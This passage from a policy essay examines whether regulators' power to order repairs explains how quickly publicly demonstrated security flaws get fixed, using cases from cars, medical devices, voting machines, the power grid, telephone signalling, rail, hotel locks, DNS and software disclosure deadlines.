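General Motors' cars had the same federal regulator in 2010, but the company took almost five years to protect them fully from a remote attack. Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues, who were among the academics behind the attack, studied the ways into a car from outside in *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*. WIRED reported on the company's response in September 2015.

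The researchers began by telephoning the car. Its OnStar computer, which connected the car to General Motors' roadside and emergency service, would set up a data link with any caller that played the right tones, like an old modem. They made an audio file that exploited a programming error in the computer, used it to take the computer over, and from there reached the network that controlled the brakes. They could control almost everything except the steering. In spring 2010 they privately told General Motors and NHTSA what they had found.

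General Motors corrected the flaws in later versions of OnStar but left the older units unchanged. In 2011 it had Verizon, its cellular carrier, stop the older units from connecting to any server except General Motors' own. Sprint later used the same kind of mitigation for the Jeep, where it worked better. Verizon's block failed about once in every 10 or 12 times the researchers restarted their test car, for reasons they never fully understood. An attacker could have dialled thousands of cars to find the exposed ones. The company adjusted the block, but the researchers still repeated the attack for a PBS documentary in 2012 and for the television programme 60 Minutes in late 2014. From November 2014 into early 2015, General Motors finally sent new software to millions of cars over the cellular network.

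A fix existed early, but General Motors had no easy way to deliver it. The researchers had assumed that each car would need a visit to a dealer. Dealer visits would have been slow and expensive, and would probably have required a recall, but they were possible. "Unavailable" here seems to have meant that the fix cost more than anyone was pressing the company to spend.

Jeff Massimilla, the company's head of product security, said the company had not been organised to deal with car hacking in 2010. The researchers largely accepted this. A summary by UW CSE (2015), the computer science department of some of the researchers, blamed the whole industry's lack of preparation more than negligence. Stefan Savage, who led the San Diego team, also defended keeping the attack quiet, because publicity might have helped criminals while the company could not protect drivers. He had seen no evidence that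 anyone else found the attack in those years.

But secrecy also removed the pressure on the company. Savage's team withheld the make and model even in private briefings to government agencies, and it is unclear whether they made an exception for NHTSA. Either NHTSA knew about a dangerous flaw in the company's cars for years and let the company take its time, or it had no particular vehicle to investigate. Miller told WIRED that the academics' experience was one reason he and Valasek staged such a public attack. The case therefore fits the idea that repairs need publicity just as well as it fits the idea that they need a deliverable fix.

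It is better evidence for outside verification. If the researchers had not kept testing their car, General Motors might have gone on believing that the network block worked. The company also issued a quick repair for its OnStar phone app in July 2015, but *White hat hacker* (Korosec, 2015) reported on 31 July that the hacker who found the flaw considered the app still vulnerable.

### Abbott's pacemakers

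In 2017, patients with an Abbott pacemaker could get new software in about three minutes, but their doctors had reason to ask whether they should. In August 2016, Muddy Waters, an investment firm that profits when a company's shares fall, had published a report on security flaws in St. Jude Medical's heart devices. According to The Washington Times (2017), St. Jude disputed the findings and sued for defamation. Abbott bought the company and released a first software update for its cardiac implants in January 2017. FDA's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Identified in Abbott's* (2017), dated 29 August, announced a second update, this one to the pacemakers' firmware, the software built into the device.

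About 465,000 pacemakers in American patients were affected, and a health care provider had to install the update in person. The FDA advised doctors to discuss the update with patients at their next regular visit and decide with them whether it was appropriate (American Hospital Association, 2017). The agency and Abbott advised against precautionary removal of the devices. No one had reported patient harm from the vulnerabilities.

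This fix was available to any patient who saw a doctor. *Abbott Laboratories' Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a notice from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that an independent security firm confirmed that it worked. The notice says the firmware helps "mitigate" the vulnerabilities, which may mean that some weakness remained, though officials often use that word for complete repairs too.

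The FDA did not treat every pacemaker without the update as a failure. Updating a pacemaker's software carries its own risk, which a patient may sensibly weigh against the risk of an attack that nobody has ever carried out. A higher completion rate was plainly better in the Jeep recall, but it is less clear what rate the FDA should have wanted for the pacemakers, because an available remedy can still be wrong for some patients.

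### Replacing a pump or a voting machine

Medtronic could not patch its older insulin pumps against wireless tampering. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (27 June 2019) warned that someone nearby could connect to a pump and make it deliver too much insulin or none. The agency told patients to switch to a better-protected model and, until they could, to keep the pump's serial number private and cancel any dose they had not intended. It knew of no patient who had been harmed.

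Medtronic called its recall voluntary, according to The Register (2019), and gave newer pumps to patients who sent in their old ones. The American Hospital Association (2019) put the number of affected American patients at about 4,000. Replacing a few thousand pumps costs little compared with buying back a fleet of cars. It is also much easier on the patient than replacing a pacemaker, because the pump sits outside the body and only a thin tube goes under the skin.

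Some patients were unwilling to return their old pumps for the newer model, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum Foundation's *People are hacking diabetes pumps*. The open radio link that worried the FDA had also let some users connect their pumps to homemade software that adjusted their insulin automatically. For them, a safer pump without that link was a worse product. A regulator can establish that a substitute is more secure, but users will judge it by everything else they use the product for.

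Virginia solved a similar problem by changing its voting equipment. In July 2017, hackers at the DEF CON conference broke into several kinds of voting machine, and someone there posted the password for a model used in the state. *Congressional Election Security Task Force Testimony* (Cortés, 2017), by Virginia's elections commissioner at the time, describes the state's response. His department asked the state's information technology agency to test the five paperless systems still in use, and the agency would not promise to vouch for their results if someone later questioned them. On 8 September, 59 days before a general election, the State Board of Elections withdrew its approval from all five systems.

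In Virginia the available fix was a supply of other machines, so nobody had to repair the old ones. Local governments bought equipment that scans paper ballots, and by 24 October every affected locality had it. Officials knew a quick change was possible because they had made one in 2015. Before withdrawing an earlier model that year, they had asked vendors whether enough machines were in stock, and the vendors had competed to offer good terms.

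Paper ballots also protect against more attacks than a patch would, including ones that nobody demonstrated at DEF CON, provided that someone checks the ballots. A scanner is a computer and may have its own vulnerabilities, but officials can recount the paper without relying on the scanner.

Virginia does worse on outside verification and on cost. The state could not force vendors to supply machines for testing, and the vendor of one system, the Hart eSlate, refused. The review's full results were confidential, according to the Virginia Association of Counties' *State Board of Elections Decertifies DRE Voting Machines*, so outsiders could not judge how bad the machines were.

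Local governments, which had bought the machines, bore the cost. In 2015 the legislature had rejected the governor's request for $28 million for new equipment, and Cortés said that by 2017 the places still using the old systems were generally poorer and more rural. He counted about 30 such places, though the press release reprinted in Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017) gives 22. American vehicle law puts the cost on the manufacturer, which gives it a reason to resist. In Virginia the vendors stood to gain sales, and resistance was more likely to come from the local governments.

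### What this does to the third premise

The third premise is that an authority can order only a remedy that exists. If "remedy" means a patch, the premise is false for the insulin pumps and the voting machines, as it was for cars. If it means anything that ends people's exposure to the weakness, the premise rules out almost nothing, because a regulator can always consider taking the product away. A more useful version is that an authority can in practice secure a remedy only if users can tolerate the result, whether that is the repaired product, a different one or no product at all.

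To be tolerable, a substitute has to do the job users need done and arrive in time, which for Virginia meant before election day. Switching to it must not be more dangerous than the weakness, which is why the FDA opposed removing pacemakers. Someone also has to be able to afford it.

Disabling something can pass this test too. When Sprint blocked the open port on the Jeeps, FCA US noted that the block interrupted no services, so owners lost nothing. Cutting the old OnStar units off the cellular network would have failed the test, because the units could no longer have called for help after a crash.

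This version of the premise makes the claim weaker but more believable. It allows for some form of repair where no patch is possible, which matters for AI because a developer can withdraw a model but may not know how to fix it. It also predicts that regulators will be slow to act where people depend heavily on a product and have no good alternative, even if the weakness is severe and the law is clear.

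### Whether pressure produces the fix

The claim treats the authority and the fix as separate conditions. Kingdon likewise thought that proposals mostly develop apart from the problems they end up solving. Virginia is a good example. A 2007 law had already stopped localities from buying more paperless machines, and according to WhoWhatWhy's *Virginia Says "No" to Touchscreen Voting*, another required the remaining ones to be retired by 2020. The state had already decided to retire the machines, and the DEF CON demonstration led it to do so a few years sooner.

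In the Medtronic case, too, the substitute existed before the company was willing to hand it out. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that Medtronic directed American patients to its MiniMed 670G, a pump that dates from 2016. According to MassDevice, the researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts presented the flaw at the Black Hat conference in August 2018. After months of talks with Medtronic and regulators had produced no fix, they built a phone app to show how an attacker could kill a patient. MassDevice credits the app with prompting the recall. But regulators had been part of the talks, so the app may have done more to strengthen their position than to persuade Medtronic.

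The Abbott case is stronger evidence that pressure creates fixes. St. Jude answered the first public report with a lawsuit, and the pacemaker firmware came out a year later, after Abbott had bought the company. The Jeep case is evidence against the idea, because work on the software began months before Miller and Valasek reported anything.

A fix can be feasible without being ready. Pressure clearly affects readiness, because a maker that expects trouble will assign engineers to the problem sooner. Feasibility seems more independent of pressure, since no threat from the FDA would enable an old pump to accept new software. But makers' statements about feasibility deserve some doubt. The academics who attacked the OnStar computers thought that nobody could update them remotely, but Massimilla said that General Motors eventually found a way on a system "not necessarily designed to do so". A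 regulator that hears "we cannot patch it" should at least ask whether a patch is impossible or just costs more than the maker is willing to pay.

If authority helps produce fixes, a comparison limited to cases where a fix exists will understate what authority does. Assume that no repair happens without a fix, and write A for an authority that can order a remedy, F for an available fix and R for a repair. Then

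P(R | A) = P(F | A) × P(R | A, F).

As an invented example, suppose makers facing such an authority develop a fix in 80 percent of cases and deliver it in 90 percent of those, while other makers develop one in 40 percent of cases and deliver it in 70 percent of those. Among cases with a fix, authority raises the repair rate by 20 points, from 70 to 90 percent. Across all cases, it raises the rate by 44 points, from 28 to 72 percent. A fair test of the claim should therefore include demonstrations after which no fix was developed, and assess whether one was feasible.

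## Sectors where nobody could order a repair

To test the claim, we need demonstrations in sectors where nobody had the legal power to order a repair. Electric power, telephone signalling, rail and hotel locks are candidates in the United States, although the telephone and rail regulators had more power than they used.

### Electric power

In March 2007 engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker between it and the grid. A generator has to spin in step with the grid's alternating current. In the test, known as Aurora, the engineers disconnected the machine, let it drift out of step for a moment and reconnected it, so that the grid forced it abruptly back into step. Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), by the engineer Joe Weiss, reports damage to 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and to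 the coupling between engine and generator. The attack needed no malicious software. According to Weiss, the laboratory staged the test because earlier demonstrations had failed to get decision-makers' attention.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has enforced mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid since Congress gave it that job in 2005, but an industry body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes them. FERC can tell NERC to address a subject and can approve the resulting standard or send it back, but it cannot write or change a standard itself. A draft also needs two-thirds of the weighted votes in an industry ballot, so the companies that would pay for a repair vote on whether to require it.

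On 21 June 2007, NERC sent utilities a notice asking them to take voluntary measures against Aurora. FERC then struggled even to find out what the utilities had done. Its chairman, Kelliher (2008), told a House subcommittee in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Resiliency and Security* that the agency had planned to make utilities report their progress. After trade associations objected that sensitive details might leak, FERC settled for voluntary interviews. No company it interviewed had ignored the notice, but they had interpreted it in very different ways. By September 2008, FERC had conducted 30 interviews, and Kelliher (2008) concluded in *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* that "in large part, the Aurora threat remains".

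FERC could have acted indirectly by telling NERC to write an Aurora standard. It used that power in May 2013 to demand standards on solar storms within eight months. Kelliher objected that the process usually took years and would publicize the weakness before anyone had fixed it. NERC had a faster procedure for emergencies, but it still required a vote. When NERC used it to try to make 25 measures on remote access mandatory, the industry voted all of them down, according to Ed Markey's office. NERC had proposed no standard aimed directly at Aurora more than six years after the government identified the weakness.

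Slides that the transmission company ATC (2011) showed its customers describe a physical fix that was already on sale, a relay that detects an Aurora event and disconnects the equipment. Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (September 2013) lists two such products, each costing less than a few thousand dollars. It estimates that a small utility would need 10 to 80 of them and a very large one 1,000 to 24,000. At $3,000 each, the relays would cost the small utility at most $240,000 and the large one at most $72 million, before labour.

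There are two conflicting accounts of how many utilities acted. In January 2013, members of Congress Ed Markey and Henry Waxman sent questions to more than 150 utilities, and Markey's office (2013) released the results in May. Of the 26 utilities that gave a usable answer about the voluntary Aurora measures, 15 said they had taken most or all of them. That figure is probably too high, because utilities that had done little had reason not to answer, and the survey counted a reply of "many" as compliance. The utilities also disagreed on how many measures there were, with one reporting that it had completed 22 of 27 and another 6 of 33.

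Power Magazine, by contrast, found only two utilities installing the protective relays. All four authors had a stake, because they worked for those utilities or supported the project. But both accounts can be right. NERC (2010) had told the industry that there was "no single answer" to Aurora. NERC's list also included engineering practices and tighter control of access, so a utility could take most of the recommended steps without buying a relay.

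Price does not fully explain why so few utilities bought the relays. Power Magazine suggests that NERC's first notice discouraged utilities, because it asked them to classify equipment that could cause an Aurora event as critical, which would bring new paperwork and audits. One utility's study also suggested that the relays might make the grid less reliable. EPRI, the industry's research institute, found that most of the utility protection staff who would have had to choose the equipment knew little about the problem. This was probably because the government had restricted the technical details.

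Control Global reports that at a conference in 2016, a security firm took over an SEL-751A relay, one of the two protective products Power Magazine had listed, and removed its ability to trip (cut the power when it detects a fault). Weiss, who supported the installation project, presents the hack as more evidence of the danger, but it also gives a cautious utility a reason to hesitate. On the five questions about a fix, the relay existed and could be delivered, but outsiders had found a way to defeat it.

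In July 2012 a senior FERC official, Joseph McClelland, told the U.S. Senate that the agency still lacked the legal authority to protect the grid directly and quickly. A bill to let FERC issue orders against known vulnerabilities had passed the House in 2010 but not the Senate. In December 2015 Congress passed a narrower power, section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order utilities to take emergency measures once the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. The president can declare one only when an attack or a solar storm is under way or imminent, and each order lasts up to 15 days unless the Secretary renews it. This power might let the government disconnect equipment during an attack, but it is poorly suited to making utilities install thousands of relays to protect against a weakness nobody is currently exploiting.

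About a decade after the test, Weiss still counted only two utilities that had worked with the Defense Department on the relays, as he reports in *The Aurora vulnerability is still being shunned by the electric industry*. He writes in *Google Aurora vs ICS Aurora* that after seven years the Department of Homeland Security described Aurora as no longer a problem, which he disputes. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without a public audit of the grid.

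### Telephone signalling

Telephone companies use a set of messages called Signalling System 7, or SS7, to find a subscriber's phone and route calls and texts to it, including when the subscriber is abroad. Its designers in the 1970s assumed that only a few trusted companies would have access, so a network generally acts on a message without checking that the sender is entitled to send it. In December 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed at a hackers' conference in Hamburg how someone with access to SS7 could track phones and intercept calls. In 2016 Nohl repeated the demonstration for 60 Minutes on the phone of Ted Lieu, a congressman who had agreed to take part.

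No carrier can repair SS7 alone. A carrier can install filters that block messages no foreign network should send. But some location requests from foreign networks are legitimate, because the phone's owner is roaming there, and the filters have to distinguish these from attacks. Removing the weakness would require replacing the protocol in every network that still uses it. Moving to newer technology has not solved the problem so far, because attackers can also track people through Diameter, which replaced SS7 for much of this work in 4G networks.

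The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), began with advice. Schneier (2024), in *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed*, notes that an advisory council to the FCC issued best practices in 2018. The agency encouraged carriers to follow the recommendations, and the major carriers reported that they had, according to Cyber Security News. So about five years after the Hamburg talks, customers of the largest carriers had some protection, if the carriers' reports were accurate.

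Ten years after the talks, the FCC was still trying to find out how well carriers' protections worked. Its notice of 27 March, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures* (2024), asked carriers what they had done to stop location tracking through SS7 and Diameter and requested details of any successful attacks since 2018. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, replied that the major weaknesses had been public for more than a decade.

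Kevin Briggs, an official at CISA, reported in a filing that he had seen information about several thousand suspicious SS7 messages in May 2022, and about attackers using SS7 to read messages and deliver spyware, according to a summary by the digital rights group EFF. This is stronger evidence of attempted attacks than of successful ones, since a carrier that spots suspicious messages may also be blocking them.

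It is unclear whether the FCC could have ordered a repair, because the agency changed its reading of the law. In January 2025, after Chinese hackers had broken into several American carriers, it ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks, and it proposed new cybersecurity rules. On 20 November 2025, under new leadership, FCC (2025) reversed the ruling, holding that it had misread the law and that the proposed requirements would not have worked. The agency pointed instead to its cooperation with carriers. Neither decision was specifically about SS7, but the first might have supported an order to install filters. The reversal left protection largely to the carriers' own efforts going into 2026.

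The limits of the agency's power depended partly on how it chose to read its statute, as they did for NHTSA in the Hyundai and Kia thefts.

### Rail

On freight trains, a device on the last car reports to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear in an emergency. The radio messages include a checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the message, which lets the receiver detect transmission errors but does not prove who sent the message. CISA warned in July 2025 that someone with a software-controlled radio could forge a brake command, which could disrupt operations or overwhelm the brakes.

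The researcher Neil Smith reported the braking flaw to the government's industrial security team in 2012, according to *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw* on the news aggregator Particle.news. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* claims in its headline that the industry had known for 20 years. By Smith's account, the Association of American Railroads called the problem theoretical and wanted proof on a real train, which he had no way to provide. Rail is therefore a weaker test of the claim than the other cases, because the technical report that failed to produce a repair had no public demonstration behind it.

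CISA can publish advisories but cannot make a railroad replace equipment. The Federal Railroad Administration, by contrast, writes binding safety rules, including the one that requires many freight trains to carry these devices, and federal law lets it issue emergency orders against conditions that threaten death or injury. At any time after 2012, it could have begun work on a rule requiring a secure radio link. An emergency order would have been harder to justify because nobody had carried out the attack, and banning the existing devices would have deprived crews of a way to brake from the rear.

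There was also no fix to install. Siemens, one of the makers, traced the weakness to the shared standard that its devices follow and said it planned no software fix. Railroads exchange locomotives and cars, so a device that one company secured on its own might no longer work with another company's locomotive. The standard has to change first, followed by tens of thousands of devices.

CISA's advisory, which appears in mbgsec's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), described the railroad association as "pursuing new equipment and protocols". According to Particle.news, the association had declined to patch the old system and planned to introduce a replacement by 2027. That date is uncertain because it comes from an aggregator and may mark the start of the replacement rather than its completion. In 2022, ten years after Smith's report, the railroads had not announced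 a schedule.

### Hotel locks

In July 2012 the programmer Cody Brocious showed at the Black Hat conference that he could open a common type of Onity hotel lock with about $50 of parts. He plugged a small circuit into a socket on the underside of the lock. The lock let any device read its memory, including the code that opened it. Onity had millions of locks in use.

Onity offered hotels two remedies. The free one was a plastic plug to cover the socket, with unusual screws to make the lock harder to take apart. This was a mitigation, since a thief with the right screwdriver could remove the plug. The other was new software, which for many locks required a new circuit board, and Onity at first expected hotels to pay for it. After burglars in Texas used the method to rob guests that autumn, Onity began to cover the cost of new boards for some large chains. Smaller hotels had less bargaining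 power. Hotel owners sued, but a federal court in Minnesota dismissed the case in 2014 because nobody had broken in through the plaintiffs' own locks.

No American regulator clearly had the power to intervene. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order recalls of consumer products that could injure people, but a lock sold to a hotel is a borderline case at best. Nobody had to count the repairs, so there is no reliable figure for the share of Onity locks that hotels had updated after one, five or ten years.

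Researchers found that they could open the Saflok, another common hotel lock, by tapping it with two forged cards. The first card rewrote some of the lock's data, and the second opened it. According to ASIS International's *Security Vulnerability Allows Attackers Unlock Hotel Rooms*, they privately told the maker, dormakaba, in September 2022 and met its representatives at least 14 times. Hotels began upgrading in November 2023, and the researchers went public in March 2024. By then 36 percent of the affected locks had been updated or replaced.

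Neowin's *Three million Saflok locks can be opened by crooks* put the number of affected doors at more than three million in 131 countries, so no single regulator had authority over them all. The locks are not connected to the internet, so a technician has to visit each door. The hotel must also reissue its keycards. Schneier (2024), in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks*, quotes a report that many locks sold in the previous eight years needed only reprogramming, while some older installations might take years, to which he added "if ever". It is unclear how dormakaba and the hotels divided the cost.

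About four months after they began, the Saflok upgrades had progressed about as far as the Jeep recall had by its first quarterly report. Fiat Chrysler had to keep reporting its progress. The Saflok figure came from dormakaba through the researchers, and the company had no similar duty to publish another.

### Separating the two kinds of delay

| Demonstration or report | Who could order a repair | About 1 year later | About 5 years later | About 10 years later |
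|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, 2007 | Nobody directly | Uneven voluntary measures | 15 of 26 responding utilities claim most or all measures; two install relays | Still only two utilities known to have joined the relay project |
| SS7, 2014 | Possibly the FCC | No binding requirement | Large carriers report adopting recommended defences | FCC still asking what works |
| End-of-train radio, 2012 | Federal Railroad Administration | No repair | No repair | No repair |
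| Onity, 2012 | No clear authority | Free plugs; new boards for some chains | No reliable count | No reliable count |
| Saflok, 2022 | No clear authority | Upgrades about to begin; 36 percent done after 18 months | Not yet reached | Not yet reached |

Dividing each delay at the date a fix became available is one way to separate the causes. Before then, an order could at most have hurried the engineers. Afterwards, it could have made owners install the fix or made the manufacturer pay.

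For rail, the whole delay so far falls before that point. An order in 2012 might still have helped, but probably slowly, judging by another rail programme. In 2008, after a deadly collision in California, Congress ordered railroads to install positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically before certain accidents. Congress first set a deadline of the end of 2015, then extended it, and the railroads finished in December 2020, 12 years after the law. At the same pace, an order issued in 2012 would have secured the radio link in about 2024, a few years ahead of the current schedule but much more slowly than the Jeep recall.

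The SS7 delay has both causes. If the FCC's January 2025 reading of the law was right, it could have required filters years ago, and auditors could then have checked the carriers' claims. But the FCC has no power over the foreign networks that send the messages. GPS is even harder to fix, because civilian signals carry no proof of origin and no authority can order every receiver in the world replaced. In 2013, with the captain's agreement, a University of Texas team used false satellite signals to steer a yacht off course.

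Fixes for the hotel locks arrived fairly quickly, and cost and labour caused most of the remaining delay. Under a law like the one for cars, a recall order would have required Onity to give every hotel a free remedy, which would have settled who paid for the circuit boards. An order would have helped less with Saflok, because technicians would still have had to visit three million doors.

Aurora is the best case for blaming a lack of authority, because the relays were on sale by 2011 and hardly anyone bought them. Markey's survey also allows a rough comparison of mandatory and voluntary measures against the same threat. After the discovery of Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial equipment, NERC recommended 12 measures, five of them part of a mandatory standard and seven voluntary. Across the survey's three groups of utilities, 74 of 85 (87 percent) reported following the mandatory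 measures, but only 13 of 36 (36 percent) reported taking most or all of the voluntary ones. The other 49 utilities didn't answer the question about voluntary measures, but even if all of them had taken those measures, the figure would have been only 73 percent.

The comparison has flaws. Utilities graded themselves, and the mandatory measures may have been the easier or more useful ones. The standards also applied only to equipment that a utility had identified as critical, so a utility could comply and leave much of its equipment unchanged. In a 2008 NERC survey, only 31 percent of respondents had identified any critical equipment. Even so, a gap this large suggests that a binding Aurora rule would have put relays in many more substations. It is less certain that the grid would have been much safer, given what happened to one of those relays in 2016.

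## Repairs made without a regulator, and a test of the claim

Most utilities did not buy the relays that would have protected them from Aurora, and no authority could require them to. No authority could order the makers of internet server software to fix their products either, but in July 2008, about a year after the first Aurora notice, nearly all of them released a repair for a shared flaw on the same day. This is the strongest counterexample to the view that makers act only when someone can order them to.

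### The domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use. A browser normally gets this address from a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or employer. The resolver queries the server responsible for the name and stores the answer for a while. Each query carries a random number between 0 and 65,535, and the resolver accepts the first answer that repeats it. An attacker who floods the resolver with forged answers and matches the number can send everyone who uses that resolver to a false website or mail server.

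The programmer Daniel J. Bernstein warned in 1999 that 65,536 numbers were too few. Kaminsky (2009), in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature of critical infrastructure*, recalled that other engineers replied that an attacker had to wait for a stored answer to expire before trying again. If answers lasted a day, an attack would take years.

In early 2008, Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found a way to avoid the wait and complete the attack in seconds. He made the resolver look up names that did not exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. It had no stored answers for these, so each one gave him a new chance to guess, and a successful forgery could also include a false address for www.google.com.

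The repair was to send each question from a randomly chosen port, one of the numbered channels a computer uses for network traffic, so that an attacker had to guess the port as well. *Responsible Disclosure* (Faber, 2008) estimates that this multiplied the possibilities by about 16,000, to roughly a billion. An attack that used to take ten seconds would take about two days. *CVE-2008-1447* (ISC, 2008), a notice from the maker of the DNS server program BIND, promised only "increased resilience" and called DNSSEC, a system of cryptographically signed answers, the only full solution. The 2008 update was therefore strictly a mitigation, though a very strong one.

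The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) heard about the flaw on 19 March. Engineers met at Microsoft on 31 March to discuss it, and CERT/CC then contacted roughly 150 vendors. Microsoft, Cisco, Sun and others released patches together on 8 July, the day CERT/CC published *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008). Kaminsky planned to withhold the details until the Black Hat conference in early August. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier described the plan as giving everyone a month to patch.

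They got two weeks before the method became public. According to a timeline from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, another expert publicly guessed it on 21 July and a security firm confirmed the guess. Working attack code was released two days later, and by 30 July someone had poisoned an AT&T server.

Kaminsky had hoped operators would patch half of all servers within a year, and he saw about two-thirds patched within a month. Faber, who worked at CERT, measured the share of vulnerable servers fall from 62 percent to 25 percent over the first month. Progress was slower in Austria, where more than 60 percent of busy resolvers were still unpatched in late July, although these handled only about half of the queries (Lendl, 2008, *Patching Nameservers in Austria*).

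Patching then slowed. Infoblox's *Worldwide Survey of DNS Servers Reveals Many Systems Vulnerable to Attacks* (2008), published in November by a company that sells DNS equipment, reported that one server in four was still unpatched. A year later, Infoblox's *Giving Thanks for Good News in DNS* reported that almost 90 percent of the openly accessible resolvers it found used random ports. The surveys covered different servers, so they do not form a single series, but it looks as if most operators who had not patched in the first month, despite the headlines, still had not done so three months later. A recall would have made someone responsible for following up with them. Kaminsky cited researchers at Georgia Tech who had detected poisoning on 1 to 3 percent of the unpatched servers they monitored.

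### Tesla's ten days and Facebook's three years

In September 2016 researchers at Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, remotely took control of a Tesla Model S. Fortune (2016) reported that their video showed them braking a moving car, starting its wipers and opening its trunk. *Free Fall Hacking Tesla From Wireless To CAN Bus* (2017) describes how they got in over a wireless connection and went through several of the car's computers to reach the network that controls the brakes.

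Tesla sent its cars new software over the air within ten days of the report, and *Tesla fixes security in Model S after Chinese hack* (2016) quoted its confirmation on 21 September. The company closed the holes and added code signing, so that the car would install only software that Tesla had signed. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, reported that Tesla had already been working on code signing for months and released it sooner because of the attack, so the demonstration changed the date of that repair more than its content. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) announced that the same team had bypassed the code signing and used new vulnerabilities to regain remote control of the car's systems.

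Tesla fixed its cars without a recall, but this does not refute the claim that recall powers are necessary for repairs, because NHTSA had the same power over Tesla as over Fiat Chrysler. Tesla may have moved quickly partly because it had seen the Jeep recall a year earlier, but its method of delivering the update mattered more. Fiat Chrysler needed over five months to get its update to two-thirds of the recalled cars, while Tesla could reach its whole fleet without mailing anything. Fixing the cars probably also cost Tesla less than arguing about them would have.

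Some companies were slow to fix a flaw even when delivering the fix cost little. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free browser add-on that let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over strangers' Facebook or Twitter accounts with a click. The websites encrypted the login page but not the pages after it, so the add-on could copy the cookie that kept a user logged in. Encrypting every page fixed this, and Google had made that the default for Gmail in January 2010. Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. Twitter made it the default for all users in February 2012, and Facebook did so in July 2013, nearly three years after Firesheep's release. The websites made the change without an order, and users did not have to visit a dealer to get it.

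### How much disclosure speeds up patching

Famous cases are a poor guide to how software makers usually behave. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured how long vendors took to patch vulnerabilities recorded by CERT and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued software flaws. It used survival analysis, which estimates how likely an event is at any given moment if it hasn't happened yet. Public disclosure raised that probability for a patch by nearly two and a half times.

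Suppose that ratio holds steadily over time, and write S₀(t) for the share of undisclosed flaws that still have no patch after t days. The share for similar disclosed flaws is then

S₁(t) = S₀(t)^2.5.

Arora and colleagues found that by the time vendors have patched half of the undisclosed flaws, they have patched about 82 percent of the disclosed ones. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. CERT could not order repairs, but it had a policy of publishing flaws after 45 days.

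The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software engineering data, plotted survival curves from data that these researchers had shared, covering 2001 to 2003, and found them at odds with the popular belief that public pressure speeds up patches. But these curves don't adjust for the type of flaw. If researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors fix the worst flaws fastest, private reporting will look more effective than it is. The adjusted estimate could also be biased, because flaws were not disclosed at random. A researcher who knows that a patch is nearly ready may feel freer to publish, and disclosure would then seem to have prompted a patch that was coming anyway. Still, a 2.5-fold effect is large enough that some of it is probably real.

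*Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012) provides some evidence that vendors also patch faster when they face legislative pressure. It fits a similar model to data from American government databases and vendors' websites. The two studies are compatible because both treat a vendor as weighing the cost of a patch against the cost of delay, and either publicity or law can raise the cost of delay.

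### Project Zero's deadline

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public-spirited body that chooses how long to keep a flaw secret and a vendor that chooses when to patch it. Without pressure, the vendor patches later than is best for society because its customers bear much of the harm. The body can get the vendor to patch sooner by shortening the secret period, even if it has no legal power over the vendor.

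Google has tried something close to this since 2014. Its Project Zero team looks for flaws in software made by Google and other companies. It gives the vendor 90 days to release a fix, with up to 14 more if a fix is nearly ready, and then publishes the technical details whether or not users have a patch. When Google's researchers previously let vendors set the schedule, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a policy page that the team still updates.

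As of 29 July 2025, the team had counted 2,131 vulnerabilities subject to the deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. Of the 1,927 since February 2015, when the team introduced the 14-day extension, vendors fixed 85 percent within 90 days and another 12 percent during the extension. These totals leave out flaws that vendors declined to fix. Schoen (2022) counted 14 such flaws among the 376 that the team reported from 2019 to 2021.

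The newest figures are less favorable. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists fix times for 37 flaws that the team reported between June and December 2025, and 13 of them exceeded 90 days. One more flaw had no fix by March 2026. The team's *Reporting Transparency*, which covers 2026, lists 57 reports that vendors had closed by 3 November, 54 of them within 90 days and half within 42 days. Six more were overdue, and 44 were still within the deadline. With samples this small, a few slow vendors can change the results considerably.

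Five of the six overdue flaws were in Google's own Android or Pixel products. This suggests that a published deadline has limited force even inside the company that sets it. It also suggests that the team at least exposes its own employer's delays, which bears on Schneier's (2025) objection, in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, that Google is not neutral and gains when its findings reduce confidence in competitors' products. Schneier was responding to a change announced by Willis (2025), under which the team names the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw.

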